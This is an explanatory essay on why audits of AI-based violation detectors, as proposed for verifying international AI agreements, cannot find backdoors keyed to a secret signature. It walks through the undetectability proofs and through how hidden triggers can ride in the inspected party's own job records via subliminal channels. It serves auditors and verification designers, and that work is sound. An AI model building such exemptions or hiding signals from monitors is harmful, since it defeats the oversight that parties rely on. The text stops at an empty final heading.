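# Why seeded test violations and spot checks miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret key

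## Violation detectors, their audits and the secret exemption

A violation detector is a program that checks records of someone's conduct, such as a data centre's job logs, a software project's files or a firm's trades, and reports only breaches of agreed rules. When a record complies, whoever receives the reports learns only that the detector found no breach. Such programs appeal to parties who want to check on each other while keeping their own secrets.

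The builder made or trained the detector, which also inspects the builder's conduct. The auditor must decide whether to rely on the detector. A builder who intends to break the rules can hide a backdoor in it. A backdoor is a concealed mechanism that changes the detector's output when a record carries some feature the builder chose in advance. The auditor can submit known violations, measure accuracy on fresh records and recheck a random sample. These tests find ordinary faults, but they can consistently miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret key.

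### Why report only the breaches

Much of the current thinking about such detectors comes from work on possible AI agreements between rival states. Each side would want evidence that the other keeps to the limits, but neither would hand over its records, which contain model weights, customers' data and trade secrets. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes placing devices on the inspected data centre's network cables. These devices compute hashes of the passing traffic, short fingerprints that reveal nothing about the content, and send only the hashes to the outside party. The data centre's owner keeps the traffic itself. At any later time, the outside party can pick hashes at random and demand the matching records. The owner then feeds those records into a sealed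 group of computers on its own premises, which compare them with the hashes, re-run the computation and screen the result for breaches. The default output is just the list of challenged hashes, though it can also point to suspicious data if the computers find a problem. Sensors that detect stray radio or acoustic signals likewise send the outside party only an alarm.

The precedent comes from arms control. Cankaya cites CIVET, a system that analyses sensor readings from nuclear warheads and gives inspectors only a go or no-go result. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay that explains the MIRI design to lay readers, describes the American inspectors who were stationed outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile.

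Some checks are mechanical, such as whether a model is on an approved list. Others call for judgement, such as whether a model's output is evidence of a forbidden use. For these, Cankaya points to inspector agents, which are programs built on large language models that read captured records and return a verdict. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compare AI agents with hard-coded tests and human inspectors. Hard-coded tests require a lot of foresight. Human inspectors can devise new tests as they go, but they remember what they saw. AI agents can also adapt, and operators can wipe the agents' memory afterwards, though it is unclear when the agents will be reliable enough. The inspecting side may receive anything from a single yes or no about compliance to an unlimited flow of intermediate results, and a violation detector provides something close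 to the single yes or no.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes and prototypes a protocol in which a language model reads one party's private files and answers another party's questions with True, False, Unsure or Error. The model's controlling program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs there. Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so a budget of 40 questions caps the leakage at about 80 bits per session, far too little to reconstruct a codebase. Rowstron tried the system on 21 public code repositories, each of which accompanied a published paper, and asked among other things whether the code implemented the paper. When the questioner held a wrong paper, drawn at random from the set, the answer was no in every case. This result is encouraging about accuracy,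 but the prototype only emulated the protected hardware, and Rowstron did not check every answer by hand. The repositories were also ordinary public ones, so the trial did not test the system against someone trying to cheat.

### Who supplies the detector

In Cankaya's design, neither side has to depend on a detector that the other side wrote. Even after inspection, software counts as untrusted unless it can be formally verified (mathematically proven to meet its specification) or the party relying on it made it at home. In the sealed room, at least three sets of computers of different origin process the same records, and nothing leaves until their outputs agree. The inspected party, the outside party and a third party each trust a different set.

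This independence is hard to achieve because a detector that learns needs examples, and the party with the most examples wants to keep them confidential. An outside party without the data, computing power or skill may find that the only detector available is the inspected party's own. In Rowstron's prototype, the inspected party already has some say in which model judges it, although it does not train that model. It supplies the access key for whichever commercial model it would prefer the auditing program to use, so that its existing confidentiality contracts apply.

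Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a compromise, an "evaluations bot" that both sides build together and trust. They say its viability depends on whether developers can make such systems competent, trustworthy and robust against adversaries, so the proposal does not solve the problem of detecting a secret exemption. Cryptography does not solve it either. An article in Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run a program on its private data and show the other only the result, with assurance that the correct code ran on the correct data. A detector with a hidden exemption can pass that check, because the exemption is part of the code the parties agreed to run.

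Auditors seem alert to the general problem. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), practitioners who worked with AI agents that help audit generative AI wanted to know how reliable the detecting agent itself was. The study also warns that a change in the failures found may come from a change in the detector rather than in the system under audit. An audit result therefore applies only to one version of a detector and needs to be rechecked after an update.

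Much less has been written about deliberate sabotage. Cankaya lists backdoor detection among the open research questions for inspection software. The worry is that AI systems trained for the purpose may hide malicious action in steganography, messages concealed inside innocent-looking content. Cankaya asks whether the chance of discovery could deter anyone from trying. Deterrence of this sort works when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss the cheat would suffer if exposed, exceeds the expected gain. If a backdoor brings that probability close to zero, no realistic penalty is large enough to deter its builder. The builder also has time to rehearse in secret on a replica, as Cankaya notes of attacks in general.

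### What an auditor can do

An auditor's tests differ mainly in where the records come from. A seeded violation is a test record that the auditor makes or selects because it contains a known breach; Rowstron's mismatched papers served this purpose. A held-out example is a labelled record, compliant or not, that is kept out of training and used to measure accuracy. A canary is a seeded violation that the auditor hides among live records so that the detector cannot distinguish it from them. In a spot check, the auditor takes a random sample of live records and either re-runs the detector on it or gives it to an independent examiner. The choice between these two methods matters a great deal.

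Most of these tests try to measure the miss rate, the share of violations of a stated kind that the detector fails to flag. The kind must be stated because a detector might miss 2% of jobs with falsified run times and 60% of forbidden requests in a language its training data hardly covered, and a single average would not describe either rate accurately.

An audit is also limited by the auditor's access to the detector. An auditor with black-box access can only submit records and see the outputs, while white-box access also lets the auditor read the detector's code and its weights, the numbers in a neural network that are set by training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because it accommodates concerns about proprietary technology. A builder can grant that minimum and still keep the detector's code and weights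 hidden.

### The loan classifier

The best-known account of how a supplier could exploit this position comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a program that approves or refuses loans based on the customer's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. The bank checks the promised accuracy on a small set of validation data that it kept back. This check is easy to run, and Snoogle would find it hard to lie about the result.

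A program with good average accuracy can still err on particular inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that randomized spot-checks, meaning tests on randomly drawn held-out examples (validation data), will fail to detect wrong behaviour on specific inputs that are rare in the data. For example, if the program errs on one profile in a million, a bank that draws 3,000 profiles at random has about a 0.3% chance of finding an error.

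Worse than leaving a rare error in place, Snoogle can engineer the program so that a tiny change to any profile guarantees approval. It can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service, telling customers which digits to change, such as the last few of the requested amount. These altered profiles are practically absent from the bank's validation data because only someone who knows the secret makes them, so drawing more data does not help the bank much.

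With a violation detector, the auditor corresponds to the bank, the builder to Snoogle, and the absence of an alert to an approved loan. Cheating is easier for the builder because it produces the records itself, while Snoogle has to find customers and let them in on the scheme, and any of them might talk.

### Blind spots, simple triggers and keyed exemptions

A detector can miss a real violation for reasons that require quite different tests. An ordinary blind spot is an unplanned gap, which arises because the training data contained few examples of some practice or because whoever wrote the rules didn't anticipate it. Anyone who commits that kind of violation escapes detection, so an auditor who thinks of trying it will also see the detector miss it.

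A backdoor needs a trigger, which is any feature of a record that switches it on. A simple trigger is the same every time, such as a particular word in a job's description. An auditor might find a short word by chance. A long random word is practically impossible to guess, but a single exempted record reveals it, because anyone can copy the word into another record and see that the detector doesn't flag that one either.

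A keyed exemption is a backdoor that makes the detector fail to report a violation when the record carries a trigger that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It usually relies on a digital signature, a code attached to a message that anyone can check but only the key holder can produce. Because the code depends on the message, a trigger copied from one record does not work on a different one.

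| | Ordinary blind spot | Simple trigger | Keyed exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Accident | Builder's design | Builder's design |
| Cause of the silence | A kind of violation | A fixed feature | A feature that the key holder computes for each record |
| Who can use it | Anyone who commits that kind of violation | Anyone who learns or guesses the feature | The key holder |
| Result of copying the feature to a different violating record | Silence | Silence | A report of the violation |

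Goldwasser and colleagues formally define the backdoor for a program that labels every input +1 or −1. The backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first trains the program, h̃, and produces a backdoor key. The second takes the key and any input x and returns a slightly altered input x′ such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). If +1 means "report a violation" and −1 means "stay silent", then x is the record of a breach that the program reports, and x′ is the same record with a small change that keeps the program silent.

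They also distinguish two kinds of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that lacks the key and can only submit inputs can find an input on which the backdoored program and an honestly trained one differ. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two programs apart even with their full code and weights. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, the usual standard in cryptography. Separately, a backdoor is non-replicable if someone who has obtained backdoored inputs of their own choosing still cannot make a new one. The construction from signatures works for any model and provides black-box undetectability and non-replicability, while the white-box results cover particular training methods.

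### A case to calculate with

Suppose a company runs a computing cluster under an agreement that limits how it may use the cluster. Every job leaves a record of who submitted it, which program and data it used, its settings and how long it ran. The company builds a violation detector to the auditor's specification. In a year the detector checks one million of the company's job records and reports each breach it finds to the auditor. The auditor has black-box access to the detector and can run at most 3,000 tests.

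The case is hypothetical and does not imply that any detector now in use contains a backdoor. The question is what an audit using seeded test violations and spot checks could establish.

Three thousand checks cover 0.3% of a year's records, which is a respectable sample by ordinary standards. If a share p of items is flawed and an inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one flaw is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that is 95.03%. Cankaya therefore takes 3,000 clean checks to give 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of records are flawed, or 1,000 of the company's million. As Cankaya states, the formula holds only if every check finds the flaw when there is one. An independent examiner who reads the sampled records might come close to meeting that condition, but re-running the builder's detector on them does not meet it if the flawed records are the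 ones that carry the key.

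## How a keyed exemption works and why no test input finds it

The company in the worked case could allow the auditor a million tests instead of 3,000 without risking the discovery of a well-made exemption. This follows from a theorem that Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022: for any detector, there is a backdoored version that no efficient tester without the key can tell from the original by submitting records. Their paper first describes a simpler backdoor that uses no cryptography, and a little arithmetic shows why testing fails to find even that one.

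### A warm-up with parity conditions

A job record can be read as a long string of bits, which the backdoor divides into n groups. The builder makes a secret list that assigns "odd" or "even" to each group at random. The backdoor silences the detector only if the number of ones in every group matches that group's assignment.

The first group of any fixed record matches the list with probability 1/2, because the builder in effect tossed a coin for that entry. The same holds for every other group, so the record meets all n conditions with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Because the randomness comes from the builder's choice and not from the record, this probability is the same for a record that the auditor pulls from an archive and for one that took months to design. Someone who knows the list can make any record match by changing at most one bit per group.

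| Number of conditions n | Chance that one fixed record meets them all | Chance that at least one of 3,000 does | Chance that at least one of a million does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 95% | practically certain |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 370 million | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 128 | 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1 in 1.1 × 10³⁵ | 1 in 3.4 × 10³² |

(The figures for n = 10 assume that the records' parities vary as if at random.)

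With 10 conditions, the auditor will probably submit an exempted record but may well not notice it. Suppose all 3,000 tests are seeded violations and the detector ordinarily misses 2% of them. The auditor then expects about 60 misses even without the backdoor. The backdoor adds about three, while chance alone moves the total by about eight in either direction.

With 40 conditions, a machine running a billion tests a second would try every possible pattern in about 18 minutes, so the builder would be relying on the limit of 3,000 tests to keep the exemption hidden. With 128 conditions, the same machine would need about 10²² years. Goldwasser and colleagues have even larger numbers in mind, such as 2,048.

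Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help. Until a test meets all n conditions, the detector's output is exactly what a clean detector would give, so the auditor submits the same tests they would submit to a clean one. Those tests do not depend on the secret list, so the probability that any of q tests meets all n conditions is at most q/2ⁿ, whatever the strategy.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the parity version has two defects for the builder. Anyone who reads the detector's code can see the conditions and learn to meet them, and someone without the code can work them out from enough exempted records, because parities obey simple linear equations. If the builder replaces the parity conditions with a digital signature, a reader of the code can still see that there is a check but no longer learns how to pass it.

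### What a digital signature guarantees

A signature scheme consists of three procedures. The first generates a secret signing key and a matching verification key that the owner can publish. The second takes the signing key and a message and produces a signature. The third takes the verification key, a message and a purported signature, and accepts or rejects the signature. Software companies use such schemes so that a phone will install only genuine updates. The phone holds the verification key, which cannot be used to sign anything.

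Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme through a contest. A forger receives the verification key and may ask the owner to sign any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. The forger must then produce a message with a valid signature that the owner did not supply. The scheme is secure if every efficient forger has only a negligible probability of success, meaning that as the security parameter n (roughly, the length of the keys) grows, the probability eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fraction of that form. Goldwasser and colleagues require a strict version in which even a new signature on an already signed message counts as a forgery.

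Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* reports that in 1988 Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues developed the first signature scheme with a rigorous proof of security. Goldwasser is also the first author of the 2022 paper, which uses a signature scheme to hide a backdoor.

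### The theorem and its proof

Let D be the clean detector and D̃ the one with the backdoor. The two are related as follows:

D̃(x) = silence, if the record x carries a valid signature on the rest of its contents;
D̃(x) = D(x), otherwise.

The builder keeps the signing key, which serves as the backdoor key. (In the original the key holder can force either answer, but a builder who wants to break rules has use only for silence.)

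In the formal definition of black-box undetectability, a tester receives one of the two detectors as a black box, submits records, and then declares it "backdoored" or "clean". The tester's advantage is the difference between the probability of declaring "backdoored" when given D̃ and the probability of declaring it when given D. An auditor who declares "backdoored" 30% of the time in both cases has an advantage of zero and has learned nothing. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if every efficient tester's advantage is negligible.

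Goldwasser and colleagues prove this by reduction, the standard method in cryptography. They show that a successful tester would also be a successful forger. The explanation below expands their argument, which is a few lines long.

1. Run the tester on D and on D̃ side by side, with the same random choices in both runs. As long as the tester submits no validly signed record, both detectors give the same answers. The tester then has the same information in both runs and chooses the same next test.
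2. The two runs can end in different verdicts only if the tester at some point submits a validly signed record. Call the probability of that event ε. The tester's advantage is at most ε.
3. Now build a forger who has the verification key but not the signing key. The forger runs the tester and answers each test with the clean detector D, which involves no secret. The forger also applies the verification key to each record that the tester submits, and stops at the first one with a valid signature.
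4. The forger succeeds with probability ε, because up to that moment the tester's situation is exactly the one in step 1. Nobody has supplied any signatures, so the record is a genuine forgery. The forger's work consists of the tester's work, one run of D per test and one signature check per test. If the tester is efficient, so is the forger.
5. No efficient forger succeeds with more than negligible probability. So ε is negligible, and the tester's advantage is too.

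The tester can be any efficient procedure. It may adapt each test to earlier answers, train another neural network to propose records, or draw on thirty years of experience with data centres. It may also use every detail of the design except the signing key. The proof covers all these strategies at once, because any strategy that found the backdoor could be used to forge signatures.

Many search methods start from a near miss and improve on it, which requires feedback showing whether each attempt is closer than the last. The detector gives no such feedback. It reports the violation whether a record's signature has one wrong bit or is a random string, so the auditor cannot tell that one record came close.

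The theorem describes what happens as n grows, but an auditor faces one particular detector. Suppose the builder uses a signature scheme in which a forger who spends t computing steps succeeds with probability at most t/2¹²⁸. An auditor who spends 10¹⁸ steps devising and running tests then finds the exemption with probability below 3 × 10⁻²¹. The bound depends on the auditor's total computation, so it matters little whether the auditor runs a few subtle tests or many crude ones.

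A bank that measures accuracy on held-out examples is also an efficient tester, as long as no one with the key has chosen or altered the examples. The backdoored detector therefore scores as well as the clean one, and a builder who promises 98% accuracy can deliver a backdoored detector that meets that figure.

### What a reader of the code can and cannot do

The proof does not require the verification key to stay secret. The forger in step 3 has it, and could write out the complete code of D̃ and give that to the tester too. Even with the full code, no efficient procedure that lacks the signing key can find a record on which D and D̃ differ.

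Someone who examines the model may still see that something is wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues state that they do not try to hide the signature check from such a person. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, lecture notes from an MIT course that one of the 2022 paper's authors teaches, likewise note that a person with the weights could inspect the part that verifies signatures. An auditor with white-box access who finds that a valid signature changes the verdict has good reason to reject the detector, even without producing an exempted record. Finding a signature check somewhere in the software is weaker evidence, because a detector might properly use one to confirm which machine a record came from. The auditor would have to trace whether the check's result affects the verdict.

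This limits the claim in the paper's introduction that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible. The signature theorem supports that claim for auditors who can only submit inputs. For auditors who can read the model, Goldwasser and colleagues rely on separate constructions for certain simple networks. They leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone who reads the weights. Obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can follow its workings, might some day conceal the check. Co-author Or Zamir told Quanta Magazine that the result might still look suspicious but would give a malicious trainer plausible deniability.

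### Why exempted records do not yield new ones

If the company uses the exemption, its live data will contain exempted records, and the auditor may eventually obtain some. Non-replicability covers this case, but the proof above does not, because it assumes that every test comes from someone without the key.

Goldwasser and colleagues define non-replicability by comparing two attackers. One has the backdoored detector and can have any records exempted on request, choosing each request after seeing the earlier results. The other has only the detector. Each tries to produce two records that are close to each other but get different answers from the detector. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker with access to exempted records, some efficient attacker without it has at most a negligibly lower probability of success.

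The definition excludes replays. A detector that did not flag an exempted record will not flag it when the auditor submits it again, so a replay takes no skill. An attacker could also change an exempted record slightly so that the exemption no longer works, and present the two as a new pair. Goldwasser and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the exempted record differ from all those the attacker received.

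They compare two attackers instead of demanding that nobody find such pairs, because detectors have plenty of them even without a backdoor. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues give the mathematical reason. Suppose that a record consists of 10,000 independent bits, each equally likely to be one or zero, and that the detector is wrong on 1% of all records. The inequality in their notes implies that, for 99% of records, changing about 300 suitable bits is enough to produce a record that the detector gets wrong. Real records are not made of independent bits, so the figure is only a guide. Still, an auditor who searches hard will find real misses in any detector, and these misses are not evidence of a backdoor, because the clean version has the same ones.

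The proof again relies on signatures being hard to forge. If an attacker who has seen many exempted records produces a different one with a valid signature, that is a forgery, even if the attacker kept the message and changed only the signature. This is why the strict definition of security was necessary. Except with negligible probability, then, any pair the attacker finds depends on an ordinary error of the detector. An attacker without any examples could have found it too, by generating new signing and verification keys, replacing the builder's verification key in the detector with the new one, and using the new signing key to produce all the exempted records the first attacker would request. The resulting pair depends on an ordinary error, so it also works on the real detector.

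How much an auditor can do with a captured record depends on what the signature covers. In the 2022 construction, it covers the rest of the record, so a trigger moved to another record fails. In the proof sketch by Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, the signed message travels with its signature and can be unrelated to the rest of the record. Anyone who captured such a trigger could attach it to any other violation to keep the detector from reporting it. Their definition of non-replicability allows this because it covers only attackers who have the model and no examples. A careful builder would choose the stronger version. Under that version, an auditor who catches an exempted violation has a single record that the detector failed to report. The detector reports every altered copy, so the auditor has trouble showing that the miss was more than a stray error.

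### What the proof assumes

No one has proved that one-way functions exist. If they do not, secure signatures do not exist either, and the theorem, which depends on them, does not apply. That would be little comfort to an auditor, because the same discovery would undo the encryption and signatures that banks and governments rely on. Quantum computers would break some signature schemes now in use, but Goldwasser and colleagues also give versions based on lattice problems, which underlie the schemes that cryptographers expect to survive quantum attack.

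The guarantee assumes a tester with limited computing power. With unlimited computing power, someone who has the code could try every possible signature on a violating record until one passed verification. This search is realistic when signatures are short, so the guarantee protects only builders who choose their signature scheme well. The theorem is also about the best a builder could do, so a builder who writes the check carelessly may still leave ordinary bugs for testers to find.

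The record also needs room for the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that records are longer than the signature plus one bit, and that the key holder can set that many bits freely. If the company could vary only 11 bits of a record without changing the job it describes, each record would have 2,048 versions. The auditor's 3,000 tests would cover every version of one chosen violation and would find an exempted version if there was one. Limiting what the builder can write into a record therefore weakens the exemption, while running more tests does not.

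The theorem covers only the detector's answers. It does not rule out, for example, that an exempted record takes a different amount of time to process, although an auditor with strict black-box access would not see the difference.

### When the key leaks

This protection depends entirely on the secrecy of the signing key, which people at the company hold. An auditor who obtains the key can take a seeded violation that the detector reports, add a valid signature and submit it again. A single query then exposes the exemption, because the detector no longer reports the violation. A sceptic might attribute one miss to accidental error, but repeating the test quickly makes that implausible. If the ordinary miss rate is 2% and misses are independent, ten misses in a row would happen by accident about once in 10¹⁷ attempts.

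The defector can get the same result without handing over the key. Anyone who can get records signed, perhaps through a locked device that never reveals the key, can exempt ten violations that the auditor chooses. A few old exempted records from the company's files would be weaker evidence, because every detector treats some pairs of similar records differently. The auditor needs a copy of the detector version that was running at the time, since the builder can remove the exemption in the next update.

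Suppose five people know the key and each has a 1% chance per year of going to the auditor. The chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 40%. The chance that at least one of a million tests meets all 128 parity conditions is about 3 × 10⁻³³. The 1% is a guess, and a builder who fears defectors will tell fewer people, but a defection remains more likely than a successful test under any plausible guess. Spending money to protect and reward whistleblowers may therefore expose an exemption that spending the same amount on more test inputs would not.

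### The same problem in cryptography

Cryptographers faced a version of this problem decades before anyone raised it for trained classifiers. In the 1990s, users of encryption increasingly depended on sealed devices and closed software they could not inspect. Young and Yung (1997), in *Kleptography*, studied how the maker of such a product can alter it so that its normal-looking output leaks the user's secrets to the maker.

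In earlier sabotage designs, anyone who took the device apart could learn to read every user's secrets. Young and Yung avoided this by putting only the maker's public key in the device and encrypting the leaked secrets to that key. Lecture slides from UConn explain that a successful reverse engineer may learn that an attack is under way but cannot use the backdoor. The same applies to someone who reads a backdoored detector's code.

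Goldwasser and colleagues point to a real case, Dual_EC_DRBG, a standardised random number generator whose backdoor caused alarm after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. Its specification contained constants that looked arbitrary, but anyone who knew the secret behind them could predict the generator's future output from a long enough stretch of its past output.

The same disclosures prompted a more formal treatment, *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014), which considers an agency that secretly replaces a user's encryption program. In one test, the user tries to detect the replacement, knowing the encryption keys but not the agency's key. In the other, the agency tries to tell subverted output from genuine output, knowing its own key but not the user's. For most encryption schemes, the replacement could leak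 the user's key and remain undetectable. Certain schemes that make no random choices resisted the attack, provided everything the replacement program encrypts still decrypts correctly.

That condition excludes the kind of backdoor discussed here. A saboteur can choose a secret string of 128 random bits and alter any practical encryption program so that it reveals the user's key when the user encrypts that string, and behaves normally otherwise. Such a subversion is input-triggered. A tester who makes q attempts finds the trigger with probability at most q/2¹²⁸, even with unlimited computing power, which is the same bound as for 128 parity conditions. If the definition of security permits even this tiny rate of decryption errors, no practical encryption scheme satisfies it.

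Because a test made before use cannot establish that a program is free of input triggers, cryptographers turned to asking whether the record of its actual use could reveal that someone had exploited one. Later work on "watchdogs", the parties that check possibly subverted programs, classifies them by what they can see. An offline watchdog tests the program once, in a laboratory, against its published specification. An online watchdog also sees the public record of its use, and an omniscient one sees the users' private information as well.

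The offline watchdog will still find a fault by repeated sampling if the program departs from its specification on a noticeable share of some kind of input and the watchdog can draw such inputs itself. It cannot confirm that the program is right everywhere, because a saboteur can pick one random input, make the program fail only on that input, and later arrange for someone to submit it. An online watchdog receives the input when it is submitted, computes the right answer from the specification, and detects the discrepancy.

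An auditor who relies on seeded violations is an offline watchdog, and one who looks at live records is closer to an online one. But encryption has a specification that defines the correct output for every input, and a detector trained on examples does not, so the auditor needs an independent examiner to notice when the detector misses a violation in live use. The offline guarantee also applies only to inputs of a kind the watchdog can sample itself. The company writes its own job records, so it decides which inputs the detector receives in live use.

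## How the builder's own conduct can carry the key

A keyed exemption still works if an auditor takes the finished detector away from the company, seals it in a guarded room and confirms every day that nobody has altered it. The detector already contains the part that recognises a valid trigger, and it still has to receive the company's job records. The company keeps the signing key and arranges its jobs so that the record of a violation contains the right code.

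These records can be entirely truthful. Many programs need a seed, an arbitrary number that starts their random choices. The company may pick any seed, including a code, and its record of that choice is accurate. People expect a seed to look random, and a well-made code looks random to anyone without the key.

Proving that a record is genuine therefore does not help. In Cankaya's design, the outside party holds hashes of the traffic, so the company cannot add a trigger after it runs a job. It must include the trigger when it runs the job, before it knows whether anyone will check that job. But it can do this for every job that breaks the rules, and the sealed computers will reproduce the seed when they re-run the job.

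Designers of such systems already guard against signals hidden in outgoing data, to stop the outside party's equipment from secretly sending out the company's secrets. Cankaya's devices do not send timestamps, because the last digits could hold information that nobody can verify. The sealed computers' outputs must be minimal for a similar reason. A backdoored detector instead receives its signal through the incoming records, which are long and detailed by design.

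### The prisoners and the missile silos

Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* traces the open scientific study of hidden messages to Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories who posed the prisoners' problem in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape, and the warden lets them exchange messages only if he can read everything. The prisoners accept, but they expect him to forge messages, so they insist on a way to authenticate each one. Simmons showed that the authentication, which the warden has agreed to, can contain a second message that the warden cannot see. Simmons called this hidden route a subliminal channel.

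*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a sender who takes a 48-bit message, adds 16 zeros and encrypts all 64 bits. The warden has a key that only decrypts, so he can check the content before he passes the message on. If he tries to forge a message by sending 64 random bits, the probability that they decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros is 1 in 65,536. Now suppose the sender secretly has two encryption keys, and both results decrypt to the same message. The warden finds the message he expected in either case, but the receiver, who knows both keys, can tell which one the sender used and so learns one extra bit. This weakens the authentication by one bit, because twice as many encrypted messages are now acceptable and a random forgery succeeds once in 32,768 attempts.

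With digital signatures, the hidden message need not weaken the authentication. In the two schemes that Simmons examined, a signed message is three times as long as the message alone. A third of the bits convey the message, a third authenticate it, and a third are left over because each message has a vast number of valid signatures and the signer picks one at random. A signer who picks deliberately instead can hide as many bits as the open message contains. A mathematician broke one of the two schemes within a week of Simmons's talk, but the idea did not depend on that scheme.

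Simmons writes in the 1985 paper that he first thought of the channel as a way to cheat in treaty verification, and he traces the warden's role to systems for checking a ban on nuclear tests. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a protocol the United States was considering in 1978, which would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each answer needed a signature that the Soviets could verify and the Americans could not forge. Simmons discovered that such signatures could hide other information. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000. The first channels held only a couple of bits, but by 1998 the most popular signature schemes could hold a couple of hundred.

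ScienceBlogs (2018) retells the story from a chapter Simmons published in 1996. Trucks would have moved real and dummy missiles between the silos, and each silo would have had a sealed unit with a sensor and an encryption module built by the Soviets. The experts had already approved the protocol when it reached Sandia, which was helping to design the hardware. The National Security Agency accepted that Simmons's attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. The Americans never used the scheme, which Simmons attributes to its cost.

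Some of this history is uncertain. ScienceBlogs ties the protocol to SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty, and says it limited the Americans to 100 Minuteman missiles. One reader objected that SALT II did not require any reduction in Minutemen, and Simmons may have confused them with the later MX. The article's author also could not work out from Simmons's account how the original attack worked. Anyone can check the published constructions of the 1980s, however.

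With a violation detector, the company is the sender, its conduct carries the message, the detector is the receiver and the auditor is the warden. The prisoners have a whole escape to discuss, but the company only needs to tell the detector not to report a violation, which would take a single bit. The remaining bits of the trigger prevent anyone without the key from giving the same instruction.

### Counting free choice in bits

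An auditor can estimate how large a trigger the records could hold without knowing whether they contain one. A choice among N equally acceptable options can hold log₂ N bits, so a choice between two options can hold one bit and a choice among 1,024 can hold ten.

The order of interchangeable steps is easy to overlook. Anderson mentions a legal dispute in which IBM accused others of copying the built-in software of its PC-AT computer. IBM's evidence included the order in which the program saved and restored the processor's registers (its small internal storage slots). Programs that do the same work can use different orders, so a match suggests copying.

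Suppose the company has 35 different jobs to run today and can run them in any order. There are 35!, or about 10⁴⁰, possible orders, so the order can carry log₂(35!), or about 133 bits, which is enough for a 128-bit code. With 34 jobs, it would carry just under 128 bits.

A code of that length could be a message authentication code, which resembles a signature except that checking it requires the same secret key as making it. It would defeat an auditor with black-box access just as 128 parity conditions would, but anyone who read the detector's code would find the key and could produce triggers. A public-key signature avoids this weakness and usually takes several hundred bits. One common type has 512 bits, which the order of 99 jobs could hold. ML-DSA, a newer standard designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, has signatures of at least 2,420 bytes. Holding one would take the order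 of about 2,030 jobs, fewer than the roughly 2,740 that the company in the worked case runs each day.

The order of the jobs matters only if the detector has access to it. A detector that reads one record at a time and stores nothing between records has no access to the order unless the record states the job's position or start time. An auditor therefore needs to know how much material the detector reads before it gives an answer.

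The following table compares two record formats. In the free format, the company invents an eight-letter name for each job, and the record gives the run time to the millisecond. The company can lengthen any job by up to a second without affecting the work. In the fixed format, the auditor assigns the names, a rule sets the order of the jobs, and the record gives the run time in whole hours, which an extra second will rarely change. In both formats, the company chooses one of four identical machines for each job.

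| Choice | Free format, one job | Free format, 35 jobs read together | Fixed format, one job | Fixed format, 35 jobs read together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the jobs | not visible | 133 bits | not visible | 0 |
| Name | 38 bits | 1,316 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Extra run time | 10 bits | 349 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Machine | 2 bits | 70 bits | 2 bits | 70 bits |
| **Total** | **50 bits** | **1,868 bits** | **2 bits** | **70 bits** |

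A total below 128 bits can still be unsafe. If the company uses all 50 bits of a single free-format record for a code, 3,000 tests have at most about a 1 in 375 billion chance of hitting it. The auditor should compare the total with the number of tests available, and 3,000 tests can try every combination of at most 11 bits. If the format is fixed and the detector reads one job at a time, any violation has only four versions, and the auditor can try them all. If the same detector reads 35 jobs together, the harmless-looking choices of machine add up to 70 bits, far too many to search.

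The fixed format also has to standardize the information itself, not only its layout. Sorting the list of jobs alphabetically doesn't hide their original order if each entry still shows when the job started, because the detector can reconstruct that order from the start times.

The table assumes that all options look equally normal, so its totals are upper limits. Anderson gives a more general limit based on entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify one item from a set, allowing for some items being more common than others. The hidden information cannot exceed the entropy of the permitted ways of writing the messages minus the entropy of their actual content. Suppose the company normally runs 97% of its jobs on one machine and 1% on each of the other three. If it keeps to these proportions, the choice of machine can carry only about 0.24 bits per job, or 8.5 bits for 35 jobs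 instead of 70.

This lower figure applies only if someone knows the normal proportions and checks them. Anderson notes that the more material the warden sees, the better he can estimate its statistics and the less the prisoners can safely alter. But the company has an advantage over the prisoners because it decides what is normal. If it has assigned machines at random since the first day, all 70 bits are available and the proportions never change. An auditor who finds a field that varies at random can ask why the work requires randomness there.

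### What limits the channel

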